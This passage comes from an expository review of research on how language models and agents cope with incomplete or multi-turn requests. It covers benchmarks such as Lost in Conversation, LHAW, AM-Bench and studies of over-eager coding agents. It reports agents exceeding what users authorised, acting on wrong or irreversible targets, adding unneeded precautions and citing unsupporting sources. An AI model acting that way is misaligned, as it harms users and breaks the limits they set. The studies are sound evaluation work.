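The user then mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls. The model adds them to its invented list as "Type E", at an assumed 85 calories each. When the user adds 300 mini blueberry muffins, the model labels them "Type F", at an assumed 120 calories each. The user explains that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and the model goes back to adjust the croissant and the mille-feuille.

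Finally, the user gives the calories in a normal cinnamon roll (600) and a normal muffin (450). The model correctly works out 40,000 calories for the rolls and, one message later, 45,000 for the muffins. It then gives 45,000 as its answer instead of the correct total of 85,000.

The model's first mistake was to answer before it had enough information, which forced it to invent details. It then fitted each new fact into the list it had made up. Simon warned about this habit of sorting new information into the categories a solver already has. By the end, the model had dropped the croissant but had also lost track of the user's request for a total.

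The model had listed some of its invented details under the heading "Assumptions", but this did no good because the simulated user never said that there was no croissant.

Three further findings suggest that this conversation is not a freak.

In the Python and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early can answer again once it has all the details, so the early attempt seems to make its later answers worse. However, a correct answer ends the conversation. If the researchers measured timing against the actual number of messages, every conversation in which the first attempt was correct would count as a late one, which would exaggerate the difference. In the other four tasks, models nearly always answered at once, so early and late attempts could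 not be compared.

The answers also grew over the conversation, ending up 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction, depending on the task. Even the correct Python programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 for correct programs written from the complete instruction. This growth is consistent with models repeatedly patching their first attempt instead of starting again.

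The best evidence comes from a test in which the user ended the conversation by saying the earlier answers were wrong and repeating every detail in one list. GPT-4o then averaged 76.6 on four tasks, compared with 90.9 when it got such a list at the start of a conversation. The details were essentially the same in both cases, so most of the 14-point difference probably comes from the earlier messages in the conversation, including the model's own wrong answers.

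### Repeating the details

That final list is impractical because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Laban and colleagues also tried a version that an ordinary chat program could use, in which every message repeats all the earlier details before adding a new one. This raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to 65.3, closing about 18% of the gap with its average when given the complete instruction. GPT-4o-mini rose from 50.4 to 61.8, closing about 31% of its gap.

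Two simpler measures helped less. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its average score by about one point. It did better on Python but worse on tool calls. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all deliberate randomness, cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 points to 2.8, but left it at about 30 in conversation. A tiny difference in an early reply can still change the rest of the conversation.

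The researchers advise users to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then paste the summary into a new conversation. This makes sense because it keeps the user's details and discards the model's answers. But it only works if a user notices that something is wrong, and no user is watching when an agent works overnight.

### Newer models

The 15 models are now old. The researchers released their code as Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* and have since tested newer models. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33% for models from GPT-5 onward. Some of these models lost only 10% to 20% on Python.

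*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reran the four right-or-wrong tasks with the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 fell from about 91% to 48.5%, while GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, scored 53.6% in the same test. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses a harder test, in which users also change their minds. After the opening message, the simulated user twice reveals a new detail, twice corrects an earlier one (Brooklyn instead of New York, say) and twice moves to a related task. The last message always completes the original test problem, so the final answer, the only one that counts, can be checked against the original answer key.

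GPT-5.5 fell from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on difficult web searches, and from 86% to 80% on repairs to real software. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11 points on the searches but only 2 on the repairs, which is one task out of 50. Three other models scored zero on the repairs, at least one of them (GPT-5.1) because it used up its allowed tool calls, mostly looking through files.

All three papers include maths problems from the same collection, GSM8K, so it is possible to compare them roughly.

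| Study | Model | Everything at once | Over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 70.7% |
| Laban and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2% | 64.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 94.5% | 69.6% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Tack and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | 82.0% |

GPT-5.2's two conversation scores differ by more than 13 points, so the set-up matters at least as much as the generation of model. One possible reason for the difference is that Tack and colleagues usually introduce a new detail with a phrase such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which signals a change. These models still get about a fifth of school maths problems wrong when the details are spread over several messages, though they solve them almost perfectly in one.

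### Is the simulated user to blame?

Liu and colleagues think the original experiment treats a failure of communication as a fault in the models. They consider it reasonable for a model to answer early, since training rewards helpful answers and discourages evasive ones. A model that lacks details guesses what an average user would want. The simulated user then adds a new fact without objecting to the guess, so the model treats the guess as accepted.

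This is a fair description of the pastry conversation, and a real person would probably have objected to the croissant. But Liu and colleagues go further and argue that neither larger models nor better training can solve the problem, because the model lacks the information it needs. In these conversations, the model has all of that information by the last message.

Their own remedy shows this. A second model reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the first model then answers. The rewriter gets general rules drawn from a few earlier failures, but no further information about the task from the user. With this method, GPT-5.2's average rose from 48.5% to 72.6%. One rule tells the rewriter to take details only from the user and ignore the model's replies, so the method works much like pasting a summary into a new conversation. A commercial memory system that stores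 facts about the user helped far less, raising GPT-4o-mini from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the rewriter raised it to 73.9%. The models evidently had trouble applying the details even when they had not lost them.

Training seems to help too. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to hold back mid-conversation and then answer at the end as they would have answered the complete request. This closed most of the gap. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep a short running memory instead of rereading the whole conversation. The model trained only on maths problems split into pieces, but it also improved on harder maths and on questions about long documents.

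Models do not always rush to answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) split questions into pieces for models that retrieve documents before they reply. Of the models' replies, 44.2% were attempts at an answer and 40.7% were clarifying questions.

Laban and colleagues believe that their simulation understates the problem, because real users get frustrated, misunderstand terms and change their minds. Liu and colleagues' argument implies that the simulation overstates the problem, because real users also correct mistakes. I can't tell which effect is larger, and none of these experiments used real users. The simulation is certainly easier than real use in one respect, because the simulated user always supplies every detail by the end. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window gave all of it only 34% of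 the time.

### What researchers left out of their questions

To study details that never arrive, Wen and colleagues removed details from questions for deep research agents. They first recorded what real users leave out. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used an agent called DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks. The agent could not hold a conversation, so when a report missed the point, the researchers rewrote the question and resubmitted it until they were satisfied.

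This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, or 87%, the final question contained information that the first had lacked. Wen and colleagues sorted the additions into three types:

- Scope, such as a period, place or population, was missing from 45% of the 176 first questions.
- Precise terminology was missing from 37%.
- Preferences about the answer, such as what to compare or how to present it, were missing from 33%.

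Some first questions lacked two types, and 6% of the pairs fitted none of them.

The pairs include only questions that somebody had to rewrite, so the 87% does not measure how often people ask incomplete questions. Three early-career researchers are also a very small sample, and experts might leave out fewer details or different ones. The pairs also don't show what the researchers knew when they started. Someone who adds "since 2020" to a question may have meant it all along, or may have thought of it only after seeing a report full of old studies. The original question would be underspecified in the first case and ill-defined in the second, and deleting details from a complete question can imitate only underspecification.

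Wen and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 mini to create similar gaps in about 887 questions from three existing tests. Where a question contained the relevant details, they made one version without the scope, one with vaguer terms, one without the preferences and one with all of these changes. Two of the researchers checked the results by hand. To test whether the rewriting was realistic, they also applied it to the final questions from the logs and asked GPT-4o to distinguish the rewritten questions from the first questions people had written. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

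The agents were DR Tulu, Tongyi-DR and GPT-5.4 running in DR Tulu's harness, each with at most 15 tool calls per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded how well the reports covered what the complete question required. Each cell in the table gives this coverage in percent, first for complete questions and then after all the removals.

| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
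| DR Tulu | 79.1 → 29.4 | 47.7 → 30.8 | 45.7 → 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 → 21.5 | 52.4 → 37.7 | 39.1 → 21.4 |
| Tongyi-DR | 84.0 → 33.4 | 43.8 → 20.7 | 43.1 → 25.9 |

These losses are large, but the vaguest questions are vaguer than most real ones. GPT-5.4 mini was told to remove "all the important details", whereas only 21% of the real pairs lacked more than one type of detail. Removing a single type did less harm. Removing the scope significantly lowered coverage in seven of the nine combinations of agent and test. Removing the precise terms also did so in seven, and removing the preferences did so in four.

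### A sound report about the wrong patients

One of the complete questions asks about the benefits and risks of nebulized tranexamic acid, an inhaled drug that slows bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. DR Tulu's report covered 83% of what the graders wanted, including when to operate and how to care for children. When the question no longer mentioned tonsils, coverage fell to 42%. The report turned mainly to patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and discussed how quickly the inhaled drug stopped that bleeding compared with an injection.

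The report could mislead a surgeon even if everything in that comparison were true, so checking the sources would not reveal the problem. The systems also cited documents that did not support their claims. Whether the questions were complete or vague, the share of supporting documents was about 70% for GPT-5.4 and only about half for DR Tulu.

It is debatable whether the agent made a mistake. A report on lung bleeding is a reasonable answer to a general question about the drug, and a human librarian could not have guessed that the question was about tonsils either. The graders score against the complete question, so some loss of points is inevitable. Without human results for comparison, we can't say how much of that loss a careful person would have avoided. The scores mostly measure how much the missing details were worth. If the agent was at fault, it was for not saying which patients it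 had in mind, or not asking.

The agents rarely asked for clarification. On the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 did so in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the test, and the other two agents in 2% or fewer. They would have received no answer, whereas agents in some of the workplace and coding tests could get one. The grading may have penalised GPT-5.4 for asking, because a clarifying question covers none of the required points, but this could explain only a small part of its drop in score. Even if every ResearchQA run in which it asked had scored zero, its other runs would have averaged only about 26%, compared with 61% for complete questions.

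Sometimes the missing detail did no harm. On a question about how the drug methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema, DR Tulu got full marks with or without the words "moderate-to-severe", because its report discussed severe cases anyway. In another question, "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent". The agent still wrote about sodium hydroxide and zeolites, along with some alternatives, and its coverage rose from 59% to 84%. A learned default works well when the user has the usual case in mind, but the surgeon's patients were apparently not the usual case for inhaled tranexamic acid.

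### Tracing the search words

Wen and colleagues traced the words in the agents' searches to find out what replaced the missing details. They checked each word against the user's question, then the agent's earlier searches, then the documents it had already retrieved, and credited the first of these that contained it. Words found in none of them counted as untraced. They calculated the shares for each search, then averaged them.

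Suppose an agent gets the question about tranexamic acid with no mention of tonsils, and its first search is "nebulized tranexamic acid hemoptysis". The first three words come from the user. "Hemoptysis", the medical term for coughing up blood, is untraced because the agent hasn't read anything else yet. The word must have come from the model itself, most likely from an association learned in training. If it had first appeared in an article the agent retrieved, the method would trace it to that article.

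Removing the scope raised the untraced share more consistently than blurring the terms did, and removing preferences had no significant effect. These results come from controlled changes to the question, so they are better evidence for learned defaults than Topcu and colleagues had for their conjecture about Bulldog.

Part of the rise is automatic, however. If an agent searches for "tonsillectomy" when the word is no longer in the question, the word moves from the user's share to the untraced share, even though the search is the same and still correct. A synonym or a routine search term such as "review" may also count as untraced. The measure therefore shows how much the model supplied, but not whether what it supplied was wrong.

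This makes it a useful but partial measure of context drift. Anyone running an agent can compute it without knowing what the user really wanted, and Wen and colleagues suggest using it as a warning sign of missing information. But it would miss an agent that follows its documents away from the user's topic, because words taken from documents count as traced.

The study also measured how much each agent's last search differed in meaning from its first. This difference grew significantly for all three agents only when the questions were vaguest. The measure misses a different kind of drift, since an agent that searches for lung bleeding from start to finish shows no change.

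The agents did not compensate for the missing details by reading. On the vaguest questions, they switched between aspects of a topic more often, narrowed their searches less often, and retrieved more documents they had not seen before. Yet the share of new search terms that came from retrieved documents did not rise, and for DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR it fell significantly. More searching could hardly have solved the problem anyway, because articles about tranexamic acid don't contain information about this surgeon's patients.

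### Why stated assumptions went with larger losses

Most runs showed no sign that the agent had noticed missing details in the request. With the vaguest ResearchQA questions, the share was 74% of runs for GPT-5.4, 87% for DR Tulu and 93% for Tongyi-DR. When agents did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Other research has also found models that recognise a question as ambiguous but answer it anyway.

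Runs in which the agent stated an assumption usually lost more of their score than other runs, probably because agents are more likely to notice serious gaps. Suppose 20 of 100 vague questions have serious gaps that lower the score by 50%, and 80 have mild gaps that lower it by 10%. The agent notices 12 of the serious gaps and 8 of the mild ones, and states an assumption each time. Even if stating an assumption makes no difference to the report, those runs lose 34% on average and the others lose 14%. If stating one reduces the loss from a serious gap to 40%, those runs still lose 28%, so stating assumptions would appear to lower scores even though it raised them.

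One published example fits this explanation. When *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that traps tiny worms, became just "a fungus" in a question about trapping nets, DR Tulu wrote that it would discuss two kinds of fungi. Its coverage fell from 75% to 25%. Leaving this choice unstated probably wouldn't have helped.

The comparison also pools all the agents and tests, even though the rate of stating assumptions varied across them. DR Tulu stated assumptions in 51% of its runs on the vaguest DeepResearch Bench questions but in 13% on ResearchQA. A fairer test would give the same vague questions to two versions of an agent, one told to state its assumptions and one told not to. That test would still measure only the first report, not the benefit to a surgeon who reads "this report assumes bleeding from the lungs" and sends the question back.

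## Workplace and coding tasks with information removed

Wen and colleagues' research agents had nobody to ask, so the experiment shows how much vague questions worsened their results but not how much a reply would have helped. *LHAW*, a set of tests from the data company Scale AI, measures both. The researchers took tasks that agents could already do, deleted one or two details from each, and ran agents with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions.

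### Sorting the gaps by what agents do

The tasks come from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, in which agents combine several connected services; SWE-Bench Pro, in which they repair real software; and TheAgentCompany, in which they do office work at a simulated software firm. For the first two, the researchers kept only tasks that each of three reference models had solved at least once in three runs. Full success was too rare in TheAgentCompany to use the same rule, so they kept 13 tasks on which models passed at least half of the intermediate checks on average.

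Gemini 3 Flash then picked out the details in each request and sorted them into goals (what to produce), constraints (limits and methods), inputs (files and data sources) and context (background such as company jargon). It also estimated how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could work out the right one, and ranked the details by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

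The name of an output file might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent can't work out the right one from the folder. An input file that the agent could find by listing the folder might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

These are only a model's guesses, so the researchers checked them by running agents on the shortened requests. One task asks for each employee's total earnings, calculated from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, in a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The shortened version keeps the files and the columns but drops the instruction to calculate anything. Suppose the graders check the layout and the totals, and an agent tries three times:

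- If all three runs pass both checks, the agent can reliably infer the missing step, and the variant is *benign*.
- If two runs pass both checks and one copies the hourly rates into the earnings column, the variant is *divergent*.
- If no run gets the totals right, and the runs go wrong in different ways, the variant is *outcome-critical*.

If all three runs fail in the same way, a model judges whether the deletion has created a different but valid task. For example, cutting "between the age of 18-34" from a request to find users does this. The researchers discarded such variants.

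With only three runs, some variants end up in the outcome-critical group by chance. An agent that solves a variant 30% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7<sup>3</sup>) of failing all three. The label also depends on the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro without asking anyone.

### What asking recovered

The final set has 285 variants. Each score below is the percentage of variants that a model solved in at least one of three runs, and the last column gives the share of runs in which the model asked a question when it could.

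| Test and model | Complete request | Details removed | Details removed, can ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0% |
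| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 | 32 | 39 | 48% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 | 62 | 34 | 40 | 87% |

With one detail removed, Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 60.5% on MCP-Atlas and regained 13.2 points by asking. With two removed, it fell to 38.7% and regained 41.9 points. After asking, it therefore scored higher with two details missing (80.6%) than with one (73.7%). This may be entirely because the two groups contain different tasks, but missing information may also be easier to notice when there is more of it.

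The size of these falls depends largely on the researchers' choices. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 start at 100% because the researchers kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that these two models, among others, had solved. They also made half of the MCP-Atlas variants outcome-critical, 30% divergent and 20% benign. Opus 4.5 solved 14%, 73% and 90% of these groups respectively without asking, which gives the 47% in the table. If the shares of outcome-critical and benign variants had been swapped, it would have scored about 70%. So the scores don't measure how often a missing detail matters in ordinary work.

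The comparison between asking and not asking is sounder because it uses the same variants, but the agents with the tool were also warned that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything on SWE-Bench Pro, yet it passed 50.5% of the intermediate checks with the tool available and 43.5% without it. That 7-point difference must come from the warning or from chance.

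The models differed a good deal in how they asked questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from the tool, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. Among the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked questions, a model that reviewed the conversations flagged 38% for asking too much, sometimes about things the request already stated. The Gemini models more often asked too little. Agents also adjusted how much they asked based on what they were told about the user. In 300 runs, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy.

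Most of the models asked least on software repair tasks. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made underspecified versions of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real Python projects, and divided the agent's work into noticing that information is missing, asking about it, and using the answer. Interaction improved performance by up to 74% over working alone. This is the best case, but it is consistent with GPT-5.2's recovery on SWE-Bench Pro. In both studies, the user had the missing information ready, but agents that didn't notice the gap did not benefit.

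### Vague wording and deletion

A detail can also be replaced with a less specific phrase. In one office task, the complete request specifies sky blue for a spreadsheet's header cells and includes the exact colour code. With the detail deleted, the request is only to change the background colour. A vague version replaces the detail with "a specific shade of blue", and a generic version replaces it with "an appropriate color".

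Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of office task variants when information was deleted, 27.5% when it was worded generically and 19.2% when it was worded vaguely, with about 230 variants of each kind. *LHAW* explains that vague phrases lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while a deletion may let them see that something is missing. For example, "the file" implies that everyone already knows which file is meant, so an agent opens the most likely one and continues.

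This explanation is plausible, and it would be a case of false certainty, but the figures measure success, not confidence. They also don't fit the explanation very well, because generic wording did almost as well as deletion, even though "an appropriate color" is one of the phrases that supposedly mislead agents. Perhaps "a specific shade" causes trouble because it makes one answer right without saying which. The variants come from only 13 tasks and the comparison used one model, so the difference may not hold elsewhere.

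### Finished work that breaks the rules

An agent can complete a task by doing something the user would have forbidden. *AM-Bench* scores completion and compliance separately. Completion means that the agent produced the right result through the required steps, and compliance means that it stayed within the constraints of the original request. The researchers adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and setting up file permissions, and wrote a complete version of each and six worse ones in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

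| Version of the request | Completion | Compliance | Both | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
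| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Poor information about the goal lowered completion by 57.2 points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. Some of these failures were sensible behaviour. In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version without a goal includes the file's location and a list of things not to do, but no instruction to count anything. An agent that stops and asks what the user wants has done the right thing, but it scored zero for completion because nobody replied in this experiment.

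To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers replaced the score of every run that asked a question with the same system's average on the complete request. If *C* is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, *J* is the run's own score and *F* is that average, the estimate is

(1 − C) × J + C × F.

On this estimate, completion with poor goals rises by 15.4 points, so stopping to ask accounts for about a quarter of the 57.2-point loss. The estimate is generous because it assumes the answer would restore all the information removed from the request.

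Poor information about constraints had nearly the opposite effect, with compliance falling by the 73 points mentioned earlier and completion by only 2.1. But the near-total failure to comply when constraints were missing is largely a result of how the tasks were written. In one task, the agent has to find three meeting times for a customer and draft an invitation. The complete request includes a ban on opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tools' descriptions include warnings that these contain private data. The version with missing constraints has neither, and its request includes the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that does so fails the compliance check, and a new employee with the same instructions probably would too.

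The versions with ambiguous constraints are a fairer test. In the meeting task, the request still rules out anything clearly secret, but the tool descriptions make the packet sound necessary for submission. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents broke the original rules in just over half of the runs. They rarely broke rules stated clearly in the request (98.7% in the first row).

The last column of the table may matter more than the scores. Agents asked in almost a third of runs when the goal was missing, but in only about one in twenty when the constraints were missing. A missing goal gets in the way of the work, but an agent can carry on without a prohibition and has no reason to suspect that one ever existed. At the clinic, for example, an agent might open patients' medical notes to estimate how long their appointments take. This would improve the timetable, and the agent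 might never consider whether it was allowed to read the notes.

*LHAW* counts a task as solved if one of three runs succeeds, and *AM-Bench* also shows how lenient that standard is. When the goal was ambiguous, systems succeeded in at least one of three runs in 39.7% of cases, but in all three in only 10.8%. The success rate for someone who runs an agent once overnight is between these two figures.

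Both studies score agents against the hidden original request, so an agent that produced a different deliverable would score nothing, even if the user would have found it useful.

### Acting on the wrong thing

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how coding agents behave when a prompt doesn't fully specify what to act on. They used 69 kinds of task involved in running live software, such as deleting old branches of code, restarting services and silencing alerts. For each kind they wrote 32 prompts, or 2,208 in total, varying how clearly the prompt stated the action (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels), and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). They used ordinary code to compare the system before and after each run and check whether the agent had touched anything it shouldn't have.

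How precisely the prompt identified the target mattered most. When the prompt named one exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct, and 9.6% touched a wrong target. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" where several candidates fitted, 8.6% were correct and 75.1% touched a wrong target. Agents acted only slightly less often with the vaguest references, in 59.5% of runs compared with 70.9%.

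The agents also acted almost as often when the stakes were high, in 64.0% of runs when a mistake could spread through a shared or live system and would be impossible to undo, compared with 65.5% when it would be contained. As in *AM-Bench*, they asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not clearly more as the setting became more dangerous. Ji and colleagues point out that a vague target suggests a specific question that has an answer, such as "which branch?", while danger alone doesn't.

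Agents went beyond the user's intention in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the system. These overall rates depend on the mix of prompts, most of which were written to leave the target uncertain. The models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are no longer among the strongest. The researchers had also switched off the confirmation step that many users keep on, and they did not test people on the same prompts for comparison.

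Coding agents seem to take far fewer unrequested actions when the prompt says what they may touch. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks and counted unrequested actions, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user hadn't mentioned. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, took such actions in 17.1% of scenarios, but in none of the matched scenarios where the prompt included a sentence stating what the user had authorised. *SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate, 19.5%, across 20 combinations of agent and model, but its scenarios were designed to bring the behaviour out.

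Qu and colleagues conclude that if a test's prompt spells out the limits, agents can follow the text without working out any limits themselves, and the test will miss failures to infer them. Yet if the prompt leaves the limits out, the test's designers have to decide which ones the agent should have inferred. A limit against deleting unrelated files is easier to defend than one against opening a packet that the request called useful.

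### Why the harness matters

How often a model asks about missing information depends on both the harness and the model. In Ji and colleagues' runs, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question 31.8% of the time in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 10.5% of the time in OpenCode. In OpenCode it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run, without finishing the task or asking a question. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking an obvious option, perhaps through a dedicated tool, but they didn't test this. Within OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 1.7%.

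In *AM-Bench*, the NullClaw harness produced questions in 26.6% of runs with incomplete requests, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the average success of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 8.6 points but lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1 points. NanoBot had the worst average of the four harnesses, yet NanoBot with GLM-5.3 was the best pair. Models' rankings on complete requests were a poor guide to their rankings on incomplete ones, where the two GPT models fell from first and second to fourth and fifth out of five.

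The harness determines which parts of the request and the files stay in the model's view, what the tools look like, and whether the agent must stop for permission. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that in Qu and colleagues' roughly 7,500 runs, agents in permissive harnesses took unrequested actions substantially more often than agents in OpenHands, which asks for permission before continuing. A claim that a model "asks when unsure" is therefore incomplete unless it names the harness.

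### Defaults that are often right but do not stay put

Most requests leave something out, and models often supply it correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do this with prompts that developers write once and use for thousands of customers. They studied three applications: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each, they collected 20 plausible requirements from real prompts, a model's brainstorming and models' actual mistakes, and human annotators confirmed that these were important. Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20. Scripts and a model then checked the outputs against all 20, and people agreed with the model's verdicts 95.6% of the time.

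In 41.1% of cases, the model met a requirement in at least 98% of its outputs even though the prompt had not stated it. This happened most often with formatting requirements (70.7%). The figure was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 93.1.

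The defaults were also unstable. The rate at which models met a requirement varied more than twice as much with the rest of the prompt when the requirement was unstated, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Across updates within the same model family, that rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the share for stated ones. The later of two GPT-4o versions released three months apart was 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

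Looking at a few outputs is a poor way to find such gaps. If each output reveals the problem with probability *p*, a developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing it must read

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

outputs. For a requirement that is relevant to one customer in five and fails half the time, *p* is 0.1 and *N* is 29, even if the developer never overlooks a failure. If the developer notices only half of the failures, *N* is 59.

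Stating every requirement can make models worse at following them. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, performance dropped by as much as 19%. The models did better with a method that tests which requirements a model already meets without being told and states only the rest. The models in this study, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3, are old, and newer ones can probably follow longer lists. But nothing in the study suggests that newer models' defaults will stay the same from one version to the next.

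### Code that nobody asked for

Programmers often complain that coding agents change too much, and the raw counts in *Refine After Generation* (2026) support this complaint. Agents' patches contained on average 242% more changes than the reference solutions, though this varied widely between harnesses. SWE-agent's patches contained 691% more, while Agentless's were close to the reference size.

Size alone doesn't show whether the extra lines were needed. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models working in GitHub's Copilot harness. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. They did the same with human developers' patches for those tasks.

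On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra lines were in tests. Outside the test files, the ratio was 1.09. Agents also had a smaller share of unneeded code blocks than developers, on average about 11% compared with about 14%. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building new features, the shares were about 20% and 21%.

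The counts are upper limits, because a block may do something useful that no test covers. When the researchers added a check on how the code behaves, the order reversed, and the agents scored 4.5 points worse than the developers. But that check credits a block for matching the developer's own patch, which gives developers an advantage. The study also covers only patches that worked, and its tasks come with fairly full descriptions, unlike the shortened requests in *LHAW* and *Ambig-SWE*.

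Some of the additions were useful, though developers still have to read them. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

The unneeded code is more troublesome, because 89% of the blocks the researchers probed changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error on an unusual input. Agents produced 83% of the unneeded code while writing the fix, and very little was left over from debugging. Models that solve more tasks do not reliably leave less of it. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Claude left 0.34. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

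*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) classifies 530 code repairs by five leading models. All the repairs passed their tests but changed far more than necessary. Of these, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63.2% solved the problem from scratch instead of patching the existing code, 34.7% changed the code's outputs or side effects, and 23.6% added extras such as plots or reports. Some repairs fall into several groups. The researchers chose these repairs for their excess, so the percentages don't measure how common such changes are in model repairs generally.

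Developers object to at least some of the unnecessary precautions that coding agents take. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) found that developers would have accepted, without changes, 38% of runs that included such precautions and 78% of runs that did not. The runs may have differed in other ways too, but the gap is large, and tests that check only whether the code works would not detect it.

Agents are also often criticized for tidying up unrelated code. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found that 36.7% of human patches mixed a repair with restructuring of existing code, compared with 21.4% of agents' patches. However, a language model acting as judge found unnecessary or unsafe restructuring in 50% to 71% of agents' patches. That range cannot refer to the same set of patches as the 21.4%, and probably covers only those that contained some restructuring.

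Agents do much worse when a user keeps asking for changes. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested five models by repeatedly asking them to improve the structure of 60 codebases. All five kept editing after there was nothing left to improve, and they often reversed their decisions to stop when asked again. Most of the edits were superficial and made the code longer. The user had requested changes, so this was more a failure to say no than a case of unprompted additions.

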